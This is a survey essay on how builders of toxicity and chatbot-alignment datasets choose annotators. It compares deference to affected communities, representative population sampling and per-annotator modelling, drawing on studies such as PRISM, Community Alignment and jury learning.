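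In the interviews, the Chicago annotators could explain what they had seen, which is good evidence that they knew more. They identified a handmade card as one sent from prison, and the faces in a drawing as local rappers who had been killed. But knowledge may not explain the whole difference. Patton and colleagues suggest that missing a threat would be a minor inconvenience for a student but could be lethal for someone a Chicago annotator knows. The Chicago annotators may therefore have labelled doubtful cases as aggression to be safe. The students may also have hesitated to reinforce a stereotype about Black communities. We cannot tell from the percentages alone how much of the difference came from better recognition of threats and how much from greater caution about them.

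### Targets of abuse and other annotators

Akhtar and colleagues recruited annotators from groups that were targets of abuse during the Brexit referendum. They collected about 5 million tweets from the week of the vote, filtered them with keywords about immigration and Islam, and drew a sample of 1,120. Three of the six annotators were volunteers of Muslim background who were immigrants, children of immigrants or students from developing countries. The other three were researchers of Western background with experience in linguistic annotation. All six received the same guidelines and training.

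The groups split completely on 62 tweets, and each time all three members of the targeted group called the tweet hate speech and none of the three researchers did. Only 13 tweets were called hateful by all six people. Agreement (kappa) was 0.58 within the targeted group, 0.43 among the researchers and 0.35 across all six.

Akhtar and colleagues measured how far a disagreement followed group lines with a polarisation index. For two groups of equal size, it is:

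P = (agreement in group 1 + agreement in group 2) / 2 × (1 − agreement among everyone)

Agreement runs from 0 for an even split to 1 for unanimity. The index is 1 when each group is unanimous but the two groups give opposite labels, and 0 when everyone agrees. If one group votes three to none and the other splits one to two, the index is about 0.49. For hate speech, the average over all tweets was 0.14 with the actual groups and no more than 0.09 with any other division of the six people. For stereotypes, another division scored slightly higher than the actual one, probably because one of the researchers often agreed with the targeted group.

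With only three people in each group, other differences could explain some of this. The researchers were used to annotation and may have read the guidelines more narrowly. The targeted group was not always stricter. One tweet proposed deporting Anna Soubry, a British politician. Two of the researchers called it hate speech, while all three members of the targeted group said it was not.

Akhtar and colleagues then trained a separate model on each group's majority labels. On hate speech, the model trained on the targeted group's labels had an F1 score of 0.736, compared with 0.514 for the researchers' labels and 0.684 for everyone's. These differences could easily be due to chance, because the test set probably contained only about 16 hateful tweets. It held about 168 tweets in total, and fewer than a tenth of all the tweets in the dataset counted as hateful.

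They also combined the two groups' models by flagging a tweet whenever either model did, which scored 0.730. Under this rule, either group can get a tweet flagged, but neither can clear one that the other finds hateful. The rule would not help the LGBTQ annotators who saw nothing toxic in the comment about fear for gay relatives.

### Predicting the targeted group's ratings

In most datasets, comments about a small group rarely reach many of its members. Fleisig and colleagues tried to fill the gap by predicting what those members would say. They used the survey by Kumar and colleagues, in which five people rated each comment and also answered questions about themselves. The method works as follows:

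1. Describe each annotator in ordinary sentences. These cover traits such as age, race and religion, as well as experience of toxic comments and opinions about them.
2. Train a language model to predict each annotator's rating of a comment, from 0 (not at all offensive) to 4 (very offensive), using the description and the comment. The model learns from individual ratings instead of their average.
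3. Train a second language model, on another dataset, to name the groups that a comment might harm. Convert variants such as "Latinx folks" to a standard name.
4. Match those names with the annotators' descriptions to find the members of the targeted group.
5. Predict those members' ratings, and flag the comment for review if they differ from the majority's.

This reduced the average error in predicting the targeted group's mean rating to 0.59 points, from 0.76 for a model given no information about the annotators. The second model was less dependable. On 100 comments that the researchers checked by hand, it identified exactly the right groups 58% of the time and at least some of them 81% of the time. The comments where it missed a group most often targeted people by race. The accuracy of the rating predictions also varied between groups of annotators, with an average error of less than 0.66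 points for nonbinary annotators but more than 1.24 for transgender annotators, which is large on a five-point scale.

Builders may not need to ask annotators for so much personal information. A version of the model that used only annotators' race, the types of social media they use and their opinions on whether toxic comments are a problem predicted ratings about as well as one that used every demographic trait. But the fourth step still requires knowing who belongs to the targeted group.

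Fleisig and colleagues recommend using the method to help collect more diverse data, not to replace that collection. For example, a builder could use it to find comments that need more ratings from a particular community. This is consistent with the fairness argument, because the community still gives the ratings.

*SPAR-Hate* (2026) describes a system in which one of a language model's roles is a "Victim Persona" that stands in for the affected person. The prompt describes this persona as "highly sensitive" and empathetic towards marginalised groups. It instructs the model to imagine belonging to the attacked group and to flag text that makes it feel unsafe or degraded. This builds in the assumption that affected people are stricter than others, although Waseem's activists were not. The argument from fairness doesn't support the method, because no affected person takes part in the judgement.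 Under the argument from knowledge, the method's value depends on how closely the persona's judgements match those of real affected people.

### Which people are affected

The target groups identified by Fleisig and colleagues' second model included Syrians and Brazilians, but also teenagers, millennials and racists. A comment attacking racists affects them, yet few supporters of this view would give racists extra say over whether it is offensive. Being the target of a comment is therefore too broad a criterion. Standpoint theorists would limit the extra say to marginalised groups, while someone who starts from fairness might consider how severe the harm could be.

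The Chicago project had a harder conflict because both sides were vulnerable. Labelling more tweets as "aggression" may protect neighbours from threats the system would otherwise miss, but it may also endanger young people whose tweets weren't threats. Patton and colleagues cite a case in New York in which misread gestures on Facebook led to the arrest of more than 100 young Black men, some of whom had nothing to do with the crime. The annotators who knew the community came through an organisation that works to prevent violence, which may have made them more alert to the risk of missing a threat.

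Another way to choose annotators is to recruit people with an interest in the problem. Lo, Araque and colleagues (2025), in *That is Unacceptable*, did this for CADE, a dataset about "canceling", the public shaming of celebrities for behaviour that people consider wrong. Their 57 unpaid annotators were 30 students of language technology, 17 activists against online discrimination and 10 AI researchers. They watched a short news video about each of six celebrities, including J.K. Rowling and Lizzo, then rated on a scale from 1 to 4 how unacceptable YouTube comments about that person were. The final dataset contains 2,094 comments.

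The activists' ratings averaged 2.09, the researchers' 2.04 and the students' 2.02. Average ratings varied much more between celebrities, from 1.7 for comments about Andrew Tate to 2.6 for comments about Lizzo. Lo and colleagues also used a questionnaire about moral values to sort the annotators into two clusters, one of which put more emphasis on loyalty, authority and purity. Both clusters had the same overall average, but their ratings differed significantly for four of the six celebrities. Lo and colleagues conclude that moral outlook drove disagreement about particular celebrities more than gender or role did.

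The small gap between activists and students is weak evidence against giving affected people more say, because most of the annotators were white and Italian, and Lo and colleagues acknowledge that they had experienced canceling mainly as spectators. CADE therefore tests whether concern about a problem changes people's labels, much more than whether having been through it does. Its results also suggest that recruiting activists could narrow the range of moral views among annotators. Only 2 of the 17 activists belonged to the cluster that emphasised loyalty, authority and purity, compared with 11 of the 30 students.

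### Objections to deferring to a few members

Belonging to a group doesn't guarantee the relevant knowledge. One of the social work students was African American, like the young people whose tweets she labelled, but that didn't mean she knew what the local gestures meant. Neither student called more than 4.8% of the tweets aggressive. Fazelpour and Fleisher warn that if builders add annotators from a marginalised group without asking whether they have developed the relevant expertise, the builders can become falsely confident that they have included the group's perspective.

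Members of the same group also disagree with one another. The two Chicago annotators gave different answers about aggression on 13.4% of the tweets, and on almost 29% of those with a hand gesture. If the researchers had hired only one of them, the apparent rate of aggression could have been 13% or 20%, depending on which one they chose. With two or three recruits, a builder can't tell a group's view from an individual's. Fleisig and colleagues also predicted how far a targeted group's members would disagree among themselves, so that builders wouldn't assume the group had a single opinion.

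The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò raises a related objection to what he calls deference epistemology, the practice of handing judgement over to whichever marginalised people are present. Those people are often better educated or better connected than most of their group, so deferring to them can increase the influence of the group's elite and do little for the rest of the group. It can also let powerful people avoid responsibility for a decision, because they can say that they listened.

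Much the same can happen in annotation, where builders can select only people who have time, a computer and, usually, good English. Some of the annotators from the targeted groups in the Brexit study were university students, who may have had little in common with the refugees many tweets attacked. If a builder treats three such people as representatives of Muslims or immigrants, most Muslims and immigrants still have no say in the labels.

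Táíwò's objection weakens the argument from fairness more than the argument from knowledge. Nobody has authorised these recruits to decide on the group's behalf. But a builder can learn from one person what a gesture means without treating that person as a representative, and can check the explanation with others. Outsiders can learn it too. Patton and colleagues used what the Chicago annotators taught them to train the students. Believing that only members of a group can recognise attacks on it would also give everyone else an excuse not to learn.

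### Recruiting by experience and through organisations

Supporters of this view can answer part of the objection by recruiting differently. Fazelpour and Fleisher advise builders to work with community leaders, civil society organisations and advocacy groups, where they are more likely to find people who have developed a standpoint. Patton and colleagues asked the violence prevention organisation for people who understood the local language and gang activity and were active on Twitter. The builder of the hypothetical tweet dataset asked about experience of online harassment. These methods select directly for something relevant to the task, whereas asking about race or age does so only indirectly.

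But organisations have their own aims, and their leaders may be the kind of elite that Táíwò has in mind. A builder can reduce this problem by approaching several organisations with different concerns. In Chicago, these might have included a group that defends young people accused of gang offences. This still won't reach everyone. Fleisig and colleagues note that members of a seriously persecuted group may be unsafe if they identify themselves in order to annotate. Recruits who can safely identify themselves still have to read abuse aimed at people like them.

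### How a rating scale can silence insiders

Finding the right people does not help if the task prevents them from using what they know. *The disciplinary soul of AI* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a project on online religious hostility in South Asia. Ahmed's team worked with six expert annotators in Bangladesh, three Hindu and three Muslim, who rated the toxicity of more than 4,000 posts from 1 to 10. The annotators came from both sides of the conflict, were native speakers of Bangla, and knew the local history.

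One post claimed that the hijab and peace were hard to combine and told readers to pick one and ban the other. The rater had to answer literal questions in the software, such as whether the post explicitly threatened bodily harm or attacked a named group for its race or religion. The post seemed to do neither, so the rules pointed to a score of two or three. According to Ahmed, the young woman rating it recognised an "eliminationist threat" of a kind that had preceded real violence, but had to follow the rules. Most of the annotators were students from low-income families who depended on the stipend. A recruiter walked between the desks, and everyone understood that they could lose the work if they hesitated.

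A low score was correct if the builder only wanted to detect explicit threats, but then it had little reason to recruit people for their knowledge of religious conflict. The builder selected annotators as if for a descriptive task but gave them prescriptive rules.

Ahmed describes one incident to criticise the industry, so his account doesn't show how often this happens. But it does reveal a problem in interpreting other studies. The woman's score would match that of an outsider who saw only a political complaint, so a researcher comparing the two might conclude that background made no difference. When annotators have followed restrictive rules, similar labels are therefore weak evidence that they saw the same thing.

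Fazelpour and Fleisher suggest asking annotators to justify their labels, ideally in reply to people who disagree. This takes longer, and it achieves little unless the builder is willing to revise the rules in response. But it would have let the woman in Bangladesh explain the threat, and it lets a builder judge an annotator's reasons without deferring to their identity. In Chicago, the researchers could see from the labels that the two groups disagreed about hand gestures, but they needed the interviews to learn the difference between throwing a sign up and throwing it down.

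## The view that annotators should mirror the population

If affected people's labels count for more, someone has to decide who is affected and which of them to ask. In the Chicago project, a violence prevention organisation had a large part in that decision. Supporters of representative selection want a method that depends less on anyone's choice. They hold that a system used by everyone should learn from a fair sample of everyone, with no group of experts or activists ranked above the rest.

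The main reason for this view is political equality. A toxicity filter or chatbot applies one set of standards to millions of people who disagree about them, and giving everyone an equal say is a familiar way to settle such disagreements. Fleisig and colleagues point out that people have averaged opinions to reach democratic decisions for thousands of years. OpenAI gave a similar reason for surveying the public in 2025, arguing that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone.

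The case for mirroring the population is weaker when a question has a factual answer that few people know. A random sample of Americans would include hardly anyone who can read Chicago gang signs. Fleisig and colleagues also object that some people know more about a given task than others, and that a model's decisions affect some people more than others. Supporters can limit the view to questions of value, such as how blunt a chatbot should be, but many labelling tasks mix facts and values.

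### From a population to a pool

Survey researchers have long drawn samples that represent a population. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026) apply survey methods to labelling in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*. They distinguish coverage (who could become an annotator) from sampling (which of those people the builder picks).

Poor coverage of the population is hard to repair later. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 60% of potential annotators in emerging economies have only a smartphone, on which most annotation tasks are unusable. Even where people have computers, those who sign up for crowdwork differ from the general population. Eckman and colleagues cite research in which they were younger and better educated, had lower incomes, and spent more time at home and alone. These differences bias the labels only if they are associated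 with different judgements. People who spend more time alone, for example, might rate a chatbot's advice to a lonely user differently.

There are several ways to pick people from those whom the builder can reach:

- In a simple random sample, everyone has the same chance of selection.
- In a stratified sample, the builder divides the population into groups, such as regions or age bands, and draws at random within each.
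- In a quota sample, the builder sets a number of places for each group and fills them with whoever volunteers.

Builders who use crowdwork platforms mostly have to rely on quotas, because the workers signed themselves up. A pool that matches the census on age and gender can still differ from the public in traits without a quota. Random recruitment doesn't guarantee a better result, though. In a Pew Research Center comparison that Eckman and colleagues cite, the best sample of volunteers was off by an average of 5.8 percentage points across 20 benchmarks, while Pew's own randomly recruited panel was off by 7.8.

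Weighting can correct a pool that is still unbalanced:

weight = group's share of the population / group's share of the pool

If a group makes up 10% of the population but 5% of the annotator pool, each member's answers get a weight of 2. Raking, a common extension, adjusts the weights repeatedly until the weighted pool matches the population on several traits at once. Multilevel regression and poststratification instead uses a statistical model to estimate each subgroup's opinion, then combines the estimates in proportion to the subgroups' sizes in the population.

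Eckman and colleagues say that machine learning researchers typically make no such corrections. One reason is that a survey asks the whole sample most of its questions, while a labelling project may collect about three labels for each of many thousands of items. Three people cannot represent a country, even if they come from a carefully chosen pool. If the public is evenly divided on whether a comment is toxic, the share of five random annotators who call it toxic has a standard error of 22 percentage points. With 300 annotators the error falls to about 3 points, but the builder has to pay for 60 times as many labels.

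Labels can be unrepresentative even when the annotators mirror the population, if some people label many more items than others. Fleisig and colleagues note that dataset builders often set no limit on how many items one person may label, so the labels may reflect mainly the opinions of the busiest annotators.

Eckman and colleagues designed a correction for training data called Population-Aligned Instance Replication. They tested it in a simulation with 3,000 tweets and two types of annotator who judge offensiveness differently. In the ideal dataset, each tweet had six labels from each type. When a tweet had six labels from the first type but only three from the second, the method copied the second type's labels to restore the balance. Copying adds no new opinions, and it doubles the weight of any mistakes in the three original labels.

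### Which population

Before drawing a representative sample, a builder has to decide whom it should represent. Eckman and colleagues raise this as an open question for labelling, and the obvious answers lead to very different pools of annotators.

A company might want annotators to mirror its users, since they read the chatbot's answers. But people who dislike a product tend to stop using it, so a sample of users leaves out many of those it serves worst. It also leaves out people who never use the system but are affected by it. A country's citizens are a natural population to mirror for a public service there, but not for a chatbot available in most of the world.

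A builder who samples the whole world must also choose between treating people equally and treating countries equally. If 1,000 annotator places were divided by population, Americans would fill about 40 and Indians about 180. Equal numbers from every country would give someone from Iceland thousands of times the influence of someone from India. Choosing people in proportion to how much the system affects them leads back to the previous view and its disputes about who is affected most.

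### How majority voting removes minorities

Suppose a builder has solved all these problems, and a group that makes up 10% of the population also makes up 10% of the pool. Five annotators, picked at random, label each comment. The probability that exactly *k* of them belong to the group is:

P(*k*) = C(5, *k*) × 0.1^*k* × 0.9^(5 − *k*)

Here C(5, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from five. The probability that none of the five is a member is 0.9^5, or 59%, so 41% of comments have at least one annotator who is a member. Members form a majority on only 0.9% of comments, and on the rest they cannot decide a majority vote without support from outsiders.

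The group's members can still affect the result when outsiders disagree among themselves. Suppose every member would call a comment toxic, and so would one in five outsiders. A majority of five random annotators would call it toxic 14% of the time, compared with 6% if the pool contained no members. Even with members in the pool, the comment would usually be labelled non-toxic, a label every member would reject.

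Hiring more annotators makes this worse, because only 28% of the whole population in the example finds the comment toxic, and a larger sample is more likely to produce a "not toxic" majority. Averaging the labels keeps more of the information. With enough annotators, the average settles near 0.28, compared with 0.20 if only outsiders labelled the comment. But the difference disappears if the builder then counts only comments at 0.5 or above as toxic.

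Members of a group that reads a certain kind of insult differently from everyone else lose the vote on every comment of that kind, and a filter trained on the labels repeats the result on each new comment. A strict democrat might accept this, since losing some votes is part of majority rule. But in politics, people who lose on one question often win on another, and they can bargain between the two.

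In *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021) measured whose judgements are reflected when labels are combined by majority vote. For three existing datasets, on hate speech, emotions and sentiment, they calculated the agreement (kappa) between each annotator's labels and the majority labels. For the emotion of disgust, 27 of 82 annotators had a kappa below 0.3. Agreement was also very low for more than 450 of the 1,481 people who had judged whether texts were positive or negative. Some of these annotators may have been careless or misunderstood the task.

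Prabhakaran and colleagues used the sentiment data, which included annotators' backgrounds, to test whether certain groups disagreed with the majority more often. White annotators had an average kappa of 0.42 with the majority and Black annotators 0.37, a statistically significant difference. They found no significant difference between men and women, or among conservatives (0.40), moderates (0.42) and liberals (0.38).

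The racial gap is small compared with the variation within each group (a standard deviation of about 0.26), so many Black annotators agreed with the majority more than many white annotators did. Prabhakaran and colleagues also left out groups with fewer than 50 annotators, including two Middle Eastern people, four Native Hawaiians or Pacific Islanders, and one non-binary person. Their results therefore don't cover the groups that majority voting is likely to affect most.

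### Ways to keep minority labels

One remedy is oversampling, which means recruiting more members of a small group than its share of the population would justify. With five annotators per comment, it has these effects:

| Group's share of the pool | Comments labelled by at least one member | Comments on which members are the majority |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 67% | 5.8% |
| 30% | 83% | 16.3% |
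| 50% | 97% | 50% |

Even after the builder triples the group's share of the pool, group members are a majority of the annotators on only about one comment in six. Oversampling is more useful for learning what the group thinks, because it supplies more labels from the group. The builder can still estimate the opinion of the whole population by giving those labels less weight. If a group is 10% of the population and 30% of the pool, each member gets a weight of one third and everyone else gets about 1.29.

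Another remedy is to keep a separate label for each group and decide openly what to do when the labels differ. Goyal and colleagues' three pools make this possible but require 15 ratings per comment. Jury learning, a related method, lets the people running a system choose the make-up of a simulated jury whose votes decide each case. Munir and colleagues cite a study in which changing the jury altered 14% of toxicity decisions. Both methods protect only the groups that someone has chosen to list.

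Builders can also publish disaggregated labels. Prabhakaran and colleagues distinguish datasets by how much detail they include. Some contain a single label per item, and others the share of annotators who chose each label. From a share of 0.2, a reader can tell that one annotator in five disagreed, but not whether the same people disagree each time, unless the dataset also links labels to anonymous individuals. The fullest datasets describe those individuals too, so a reader can check whether the people who disagree have something in common.

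Prabhakaran and colleagues ask dataset builders to release each annotator's labels, include annotators' backgrounds where they can do so responsibly, and document how they recruited the annotators.

### Census samples and regional quotas

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) combined several of these methods for chatbots in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 English-speaking people through Prolific, an online research platform. One sample from the United Kingdom and one from the United States, each of at least 300 people, matched simplified census figures for age, ethnicity and gender. For the rest of the world, they ran 33 national studies, with quotas that gave each global region a similar number of places. They balanced each national sample by gender where they could.

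Participants described themselves and their values, then held about six conversations with chatbots. Two could be about anything, two were about something important to the participant, and two were about something on which people in the participant's community or country disagree. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", with no guidelines on what made an answer good. Kirk and colleagues published the resulting 8,011 conversations with every rating linked to an anonymous profile, and left others to decide how to aggregate the ratings.

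Even with the quotas, the two census samples differed somewhat from recent census data, and the dataset as a whole leaned towards white, Western and educated people. Including two full national samples added to the Western lean. Kirk and colleagues accepted this because census-matched samples were available only for those two countries.

Kirk and colleagues also used the ratings to simulate different groups choosing a model for everyone. In each of many runs, a randomly drawn group of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people picked the model it rated highest on average, and the researchers measured how well that model suited other people in the same country. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that suited the population badly. In the US sample, all-male groups also chose worse for the population than mixed groups did.

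Groups of 100 white Americans made choices that suited the population as a whole slightly better than the choices of representative groups of 100, but suited non-white people worse. A builder who looked only at average satisfaction would have preferred the all-white groups. A representative pool therefore doesn't protect minorities if the builder judges success by an average, for much the same reason that it doesn't protect them under majority voting.

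When Americans saw the most popular model's answer beside those of three random competitors, they gave it the top rating only 45% of the time. This suggests that a fair vote on a single chatbot would still leave many people preferring a different one. However, the participants were choosing between finished models, and training a new one could produce a better compromise.

### Sampling the answers as well as the people

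Before building Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues ran a much larger survey to test how well models' answers cover people's preferences. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each national sample was representative by age, gender, education and region, and the US sample also by race.

Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests and chose among four answers in a local language. Three were written to differ in values, for example by favouring tradition, favouring secular reasoning or balancing the two. The fourth was a standard answer from a Llama model. Most people's choices averaged near the balanced position, but every country had substantial numbers of people at each end.

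The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models. Nearly all the English answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and only 41% of people's preference scores fell within the models' range. If a builder had asked all 15,000 people to choose between such answers, most of their disagreement would have gone unrecorded, despite the excellent sample.

PRISM has this weakness, even though its answers came from 21 models. Zhang and colleagues tried four standard methods of steering or training a model with PRISM's original answers, and none worked well for making the model reflect either end of the scales they tested. They then asked a single model to write four answers at once that represented diverse values. The share of answer sets with at least one traditional option rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one option that stressed economic and physical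 security rose from 30% to 53%. All four methods worked better on data built this way.

Zhang and colleagues used this technique to collect the 233,319 comparisons in Community Alignment from annotators in the same five countries. They balanced the samples by age, gender and ethnicity and published the choices, 44% of them with a written explanation. The dataset is useful for studying how people differ, but a simple majority of its choices would not give the opinion of the five countries' combined population. India has about four times as many people as the United States, so a builder who wanted the combined opinion would have to weight the countries by population.

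### Asking the public about a company's rules

Annotators can also help decide the rules that other annotators and models apply. OpenAI tried this with its Model Spec, a public document describing how its models should behave. In February 2025, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentioned pilot studies with about 1,000 people. In August, the company reported on the survey behind the CoVal dataset.

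Participants did not read the Model Spec. Each ranked answers to between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and explained the rankings. OpenAI then had one of its models, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Spec. On average, people agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was highest on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lowest on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

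The 80% figure probably overstates support for the written rules. OpenAI acknowledged that the model's earlier training included human preference data, which may have influenced how the model interpreted the rules. OpenAI also chose the prompts, so agreement might be lower on subjects it left out.

OpenAI used two methods to turn disagreements into amendments. In one, a model proposed changes and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes. The researcher inferred from one conversation that participants wanted a chatbot to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed. OpenAI staff then reviewed the proposals, adopting some, postponing others and rejecting the rest. Nobody asked the participants whether the final wording expressed what they meant.

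One change that OpenAI adopted clarified that its models may write political content for a broad or unspecified audience, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025). The company did not adopt two other views that had public support:

- Participants wanted the models to produce more political content tailored to particular audiences. OpenAI refused because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale.
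- Participants favoured allowing erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI postponed the change until it had done more research and product development.

The first decision has a reasonable defence. Participants judged one answer at a time, and a single tailored message may look harmless even if millions would not. But both subjects were among those on which the public and the Model Spec disagreed most. If a company can set aside public opinion in such cases, the survey informs its decision without giving the public a share in it. A stronger version of the democratic view would require the company to tell participants about the wider risks, let them deliberate, and commit in advance to following the result or publishing its reasons for refusing.

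The work continued in 2026 with CoVal, and OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is still investing in collective alignment, its name for this kind of public input.

### How often builders recruit representative pools

Projects like these are unusual. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (Romberg, Maurer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 103 datasets on what makes an argument good or persuasive, and found only five whose creators tried to balance their annotators by sociodemographic or similar traits. One of the five used a sample meant to represent the US population, and another used a sample meant to represent German internet users. The others balanced gender, political ideology or the debating circuits annotators came from.

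Builders much more often used students or whoever else was available, as they did for 22 datasets. For 18, they chose people who agreed with experts. In three cases they excluded annotators for disagreeing with the others, which makes a pool less representative of any divided population. For 45 datasets, they reported nothing about who the annotators were. Only 24 datasets include individual labels.

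Builders who recruit the usual convenient groups, such as students, experts and crowdworkers, cannot treat one as a substitute for another. Romberg and colleagues compared ratings that all three groups had given to 304 debate arguments, on a scale from 1 to 3. A model that perfectly predicted the experts' average rating for overall quality would still have missed the students' average by 0.69 points. The students and experts differed in training as well as background, so this doesn't prove that a demographically representative pool would have given different ratings.

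The broader review by Munir and colleagues covers 346 papers on annotation from 2020 to 2025. They classified 72.8% of the papers as focused on the Global North, 10.1% on the Global South, and 9.5% on both. The annotators may have lived outside the regions the papers focused on, but these figures still suggest that few builders have tried to represent the world's population.

Munir and colleagues strongly criticise majority voting for silencing minorities, but they don't propose demographic quotas as the main solution. They think categories such as age, gender and race oversimplify people's identities and are a poor guide to what people know. They would rather match annotators to tasks by experience, even though the resulting pool might look nothing like the population.

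## The view that individuals, not demographic groups, are the right unit

Some researchers take Munir and colleagues' doubts about demographic categories further and treat the individual annotator as the unit to recruit, record and model. They want builders to keep each person's labels under an anonymous identifier, train models that distinguish between annotators, and select people for experience or attitudes relevant to the task.

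### Group averages and individual judgements

The main argument is that selecting annotators by demographics invites the ecological fallacy, inferring how an individual behaves from a group's average behaviour. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues point out in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) that even if white annotators are on average more likely to label African American English as toxic, this isn't true of every white annotator.

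The more demographic groups overlap, the less reliably an annotator's group predicts their judgement. In the sentiment data that Prabhakaran and colleagues analysed, the gap between white and Black annotators' average agreement with the majority was small compared with the variation within each group. If the scores in both groups follow a bell curve, there is about a 45% chance that a randomly chosen Black annotator agrees with the majority more than a randomly chosen white annotator does. A builder who hired one Black annotator to add a dissenting view would succeed only slightly more often than by chance.

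The fallacy is an objection to recruiting two or three people and expecting each of them to judge as their group does on average. Several hundred people from each group would reliably show the difference between the averages, so the fallacy is no objection to measuring how groups differ, or to adding people from a group that is missing from a large pool.

### Selecting for experience and attitudes

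A builder who stops selecting annotators by demographics can select them by relevant experience, as the builder of the hypothetical tweet dataset does, or by attitudes. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works on annotator disagreement, cites research in which moral values influenced judgements of offensiveness more than geographic or cultural background did. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites research on labelling sexism and misogyny in which attitudes directly related to the task mattered more than demographics. Both findings are consistent with what Lo and colleagues found about the canceling of celebrities.

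Questions about moral or political attitudes can be more intrusive than questions about age, and people may not answer them honestly. A builder can also use the answers to fill the pool with people who agree with it, or to remove people whose attitudes it objects to, such as racist beliefs.

Individuals are not fully consistent either. Xu and Jurgens report that annotators contradicted themselves about 25% of the time across four language tasks. A builder therefore needs many labels from each person to tell a settled view from a momentary one.

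### A shared model with one output per annotator

Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, argue that majority voting can make labels inconsistent even when every annotator is consistent. Suppose two posts contain the same insult and different people label each post. If most of the first group object to the insult and most of the second group don't, the dataset will call one post hateful and the other harmless. Their method avoids this by keeping the annotators apart until the end:

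1. A language model turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its content. All the annotators share this part.
2. Each annotator has a separate output layer, which turns the numbers into a prediction of that person's label.
3. During training, the system compares each output only with labels that the person actually gave. Errors adjust both that person's layer and the shared part.
4. For a new text, every output makes a prediction. The builder combines the predictions by majority vote or by any other rule.

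Training reduces the total error over all the labels that exist:

total error = Σ_i Σ_(j in A_i) loss(y_ij, p_j(x_i))

Here x_i is a text, A_i is the set of people who labelled it, y_ij is the label person *j* gave it, and p_j(x_i) is the prediction for that person. Missing labels are not a problem, because the sum includes only the people who labelled each text.

Davani and colleagues tested this method on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which a pool of 18 people had labelled for hate speech. The method predicted the majority label slightly better than a model trained on majority labels, with an F1 score of 0.595 against 0.573. Eighteen separate models did worse (0.535) and took seven times as long to train, because each one learned only from the posts its own annotator had labelled.

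The separate outputs also provide a measure of uncertainty. Davani and colleagues calculated how much the predictions for each post varied, on a scale from 0 to 0.25. The average was 0.049 when the combined prediction was right and 0.170 when it was wrong. A platform could send posts with highly varied predictions to human moderators.

Results were weaker on a set of Reddit comments that 82 people had labelled for six emotions. The method beat the ordinary model on only two of the six. Many annotators labelled few comments, and some never marked a given emotion in the training data, so the model had no positive examples for predicting their labels for that emotion. After Davani and colleagues dropped 29 people with too few labels, the method did better on four emotions, though the scores still largely overlapped. But dropping annotators with few labels gives the busiest annotators even more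 influence.

Later methods need less from each annotator. Some replace the separate output with a short list of learned numbers for each person, which, according to Xu and Jurgens, allows a model to cover thousands of annotators. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) clusters annotators by how much they agree and models the clusters, which predicted labels better than majority voting or modelling each annotator individually. The clusters come from the labels, so the builder doesn't have to ask anyone's race or gender. A cluster is still a group, though, and the method may average out the judgements of someone who fits none of the clusters well.

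### Jury learning

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, build their simulated juries out of models of individual annotators. They used the ratings from the survey by Kumar and colleagues, which run from 0 to 4. The system works as follows:

1. The user, who runs the filter, describes the members of a jury, usually with twelve seats. A seat might be for any woman, or for a Black LGBTQ+ woman.
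2. The system fills each seat by drawing at random from the real annotators who match its description.
3. It predicts how each of these jurors would rate the comment. The prediction draws on the text, the juror's recorded traits and what the model has learned about that particular juror, much as a film service predicts a customer's ratings.
4. It averages the twelve predicted ratings.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 with 100 different draws and takes the median of the 100 averages.

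In symbols, where J_t is the jury in draw *t* and r_j(x) is the predicted rating of comment *x* by juror *j*:

verdict(x) = median over t = 1, …, 100 of [(1/12) × Σ_(j in J_t) r_j(x)]

Using the median keeps a few unusual juries from skewing the verdict. The system also shows how the juries' verdicts were spread. If 85% of juries call a comment toxic and 15% do not, the user can see that the result depends partly on which people happened to be chosen as jurors.

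The model predicted individuals' ratings of new comments with an average error of 0.61 points, compared with 0.90 for a standard model that gives everyone the same prediction. A version given each annotator's demographic groups but not their identity had an error of 0.81. Group information therefore accounted for a little under a third of the improvement, and individual identity for the rest. The improvement was largest for Black annotators, for whom the model's average error fell from 1.12 to 0.65.

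Gordon and colleagues then asked moderators from Discord and Reddit to compose juries for an imaginary platform. In the 16 juries they analysed, the share of non-white members was 2.9 times that in the original data, and the share of non-binary members was 31.5 times as high. Using these juries instead of a standard classifier changed 14% of toxicity decisions, the figure Munir and colleagues cite. The original annotators had disagreed more than usual about the affected comments. Gordon and colleagues did not compare these juries with one that matched the original pool, so some of the changes may come from the new model rather than the juries' composition.

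Jury learning models individuals, but its users still choose jurors by demographics. The moderators could fill seats only by gender, race and political affiliation. Gordon and colleagues recognise the risk of the ecological fallacy. Their interface shows where each juror stands within the range of their group, and it prevents users from filling seats for a group with too few annotators in the data. People can still mistake a single verdict for the group's view.

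Choosing the jury also gives the user a good deal of power. A user could exclude a group that the comments target, or choose racist jurors and get a racist filter. Gordon and colleagues want platforms to publish their juries' composition so that the people affected can challenge it. They also warn that a platform could blame its jury for decisions that are the platform's responsibility. The jurors have even less control than the public. Someone who rated about 20 comments for a survey may have their votes simulated on thousands of others, with no chance to object or change their mind.

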